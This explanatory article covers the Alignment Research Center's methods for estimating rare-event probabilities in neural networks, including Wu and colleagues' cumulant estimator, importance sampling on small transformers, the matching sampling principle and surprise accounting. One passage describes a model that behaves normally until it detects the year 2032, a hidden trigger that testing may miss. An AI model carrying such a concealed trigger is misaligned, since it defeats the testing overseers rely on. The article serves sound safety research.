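Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events. In a network of width 256, they replaced the last layer of activation functions with units that output 1 if their input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so each unit's average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. They used K = 3, which took as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700.

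At probabilities around 1 in 570,000, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,700, the method's error was under 30%. Sampling would have had an error of about 1,000% and would have needed over 6 million runs to match the method. The method outperformed every alternative tested until probabilities fell to roughly 1 in 50 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero, so none would give a useful estimate for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

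Comparing Wu and colleagues' method with two alternatives helps show where its accuracy comes from. The first alternative used sampling to estimate the mean and variance of each final unit's input, then assumed a bell curve. The second also used sampling to estimate the third-order cumulant, and it was more accurate, so the departure from a bell curve matters. Wu and colleagues' method was more accurate still, so it estimated the cumulants better than sampling did.

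The probability of a rare event is harder to estimate in language models than in random networks, because the weights come from training. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that rare events matter because a failure that is very rare in testing can become common when the inputs change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 1 to 4 layers.

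One group of methods uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output, tests them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the output occurs only after three particular words, each with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000. If we test only inputs with these words and multiply the observed rate by 10⁻⁹, a few hundred runs are enough to estimate the output's probability. The other group fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare output. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling counts only the triggers that the search finds, and a model that produces the output only in a particular year may be hard to trigger from outside.

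Knowing how a network works could save far more computation. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and we can estimate it with about 3 million runs instead of 10¹⁸. But if the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher, so we need a good reason to think the conditions are independent before relying on the estimate.

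### Can structure always match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center's goal of matching sampling rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that an estimator can match sampling on any network if it receives a good enough explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the network's list of weights. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center hasn't defined formally. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has.

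The argument for the conjecture is that if a network's average output differs from what we would expect by more than chance would explain, something must be causing the difference. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, and we would expect it to output 1 on 50% of inputs, but it does so on 49%. Perhaps the outputs of several parts of the circuit are correlated because those parts reuse the same bits. The explanation can then describe the correlations, and the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

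Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible values. The only useful explanation is that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator has to check the values. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes that half of the rest give 1. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of that of sampling 512 random inputs, because sampling repeats some values and assumes that the unchecked ones resemble the checked ones. This advantage is modest, which is why the conjecture claims only that estimators can match sampling in general. The Center expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

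The principle remains a conjecture. According to the 2025 post, if an estimator given an explanation does worse than sampling, the explanation must be incomplete. This makes the principle hard to refute, because any failure could mean that we need a better explanation.

### Charging an explanation for its length

Surprise accounting, the proposed test for one-sided arguments, can also tell a good explanation from a list that merely repeats the facts. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares explanations by adding two costs:

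total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both are measured in bits, where an outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p). The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

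| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs was equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each adds one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes the result less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The last pattern shows that the two halves are always opposite, so one of them is always TRUE.

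The third row shows why judging one step at a time can be a mistake. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it is barely worthwhile. If it had taken one bit more, someone following Russell and Wefald's simplified rule would have stopped there and missed the next step, which takes 7 bits and saves 91.

Always using the narrowest class is also a mistake under this accounting. Listing the output for each of the 256 inputs leaves no surprise, but the list itself takes 256 bits, the same total as with no explanation. If a network has memorised some facts, though, a list may be the best explanation of its behaviour.

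The number of bits an explanation takes again depends on the reference class. Pointing out the OR gate takes one bit if we assume each gate in the circuit was equally likely to be AND or OR, but 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely. Surprise accounting also doesn't measure running time, and a short explanation can take a long time to use. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* therefore uses surprise accounting to judge whether somebody fully understands a network, and compares squared error with computation for practical purposes.

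### Trained networks

Wu and colleagues' guarantees cover only random weights, but they also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. At each step, they estimated the imitation error without running any inputs and adjusted the small network to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with random inputs. One possible reason is that the guarantees don't hold for a partly trained network. Another is that sampling errors are random and tend to average out over many steps, while the estimate's errors may push in the same direction each time.

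In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported progress on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and only the second set of weights trained. The method for random networks drops the higher-order cumulants because they are small, but training could make them the largest cumulants. The Center's planned method instead takes a description of the network as part of the explanation, but the Center hadn't yet worked out how to do the remaining calculation efficiently in every case.

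Finding an explanation also uses computation. In one version of the matching sampling principle, a program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking no longer than the training itself, up to a constant factor. Training a network and being able to estimate its behaviour would then take roughly twice as much computation as training alone. But the Alignment Research Center said in a 2026 account of its work that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

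*returning to arc*, a 2026 post by the Center's executive director, separates two bets. The first, which it rates very likely, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which it rates less likely than not, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. If the second bet fails, a more detailed explanation of a large network might exist but take more computation to find than any budget allows.
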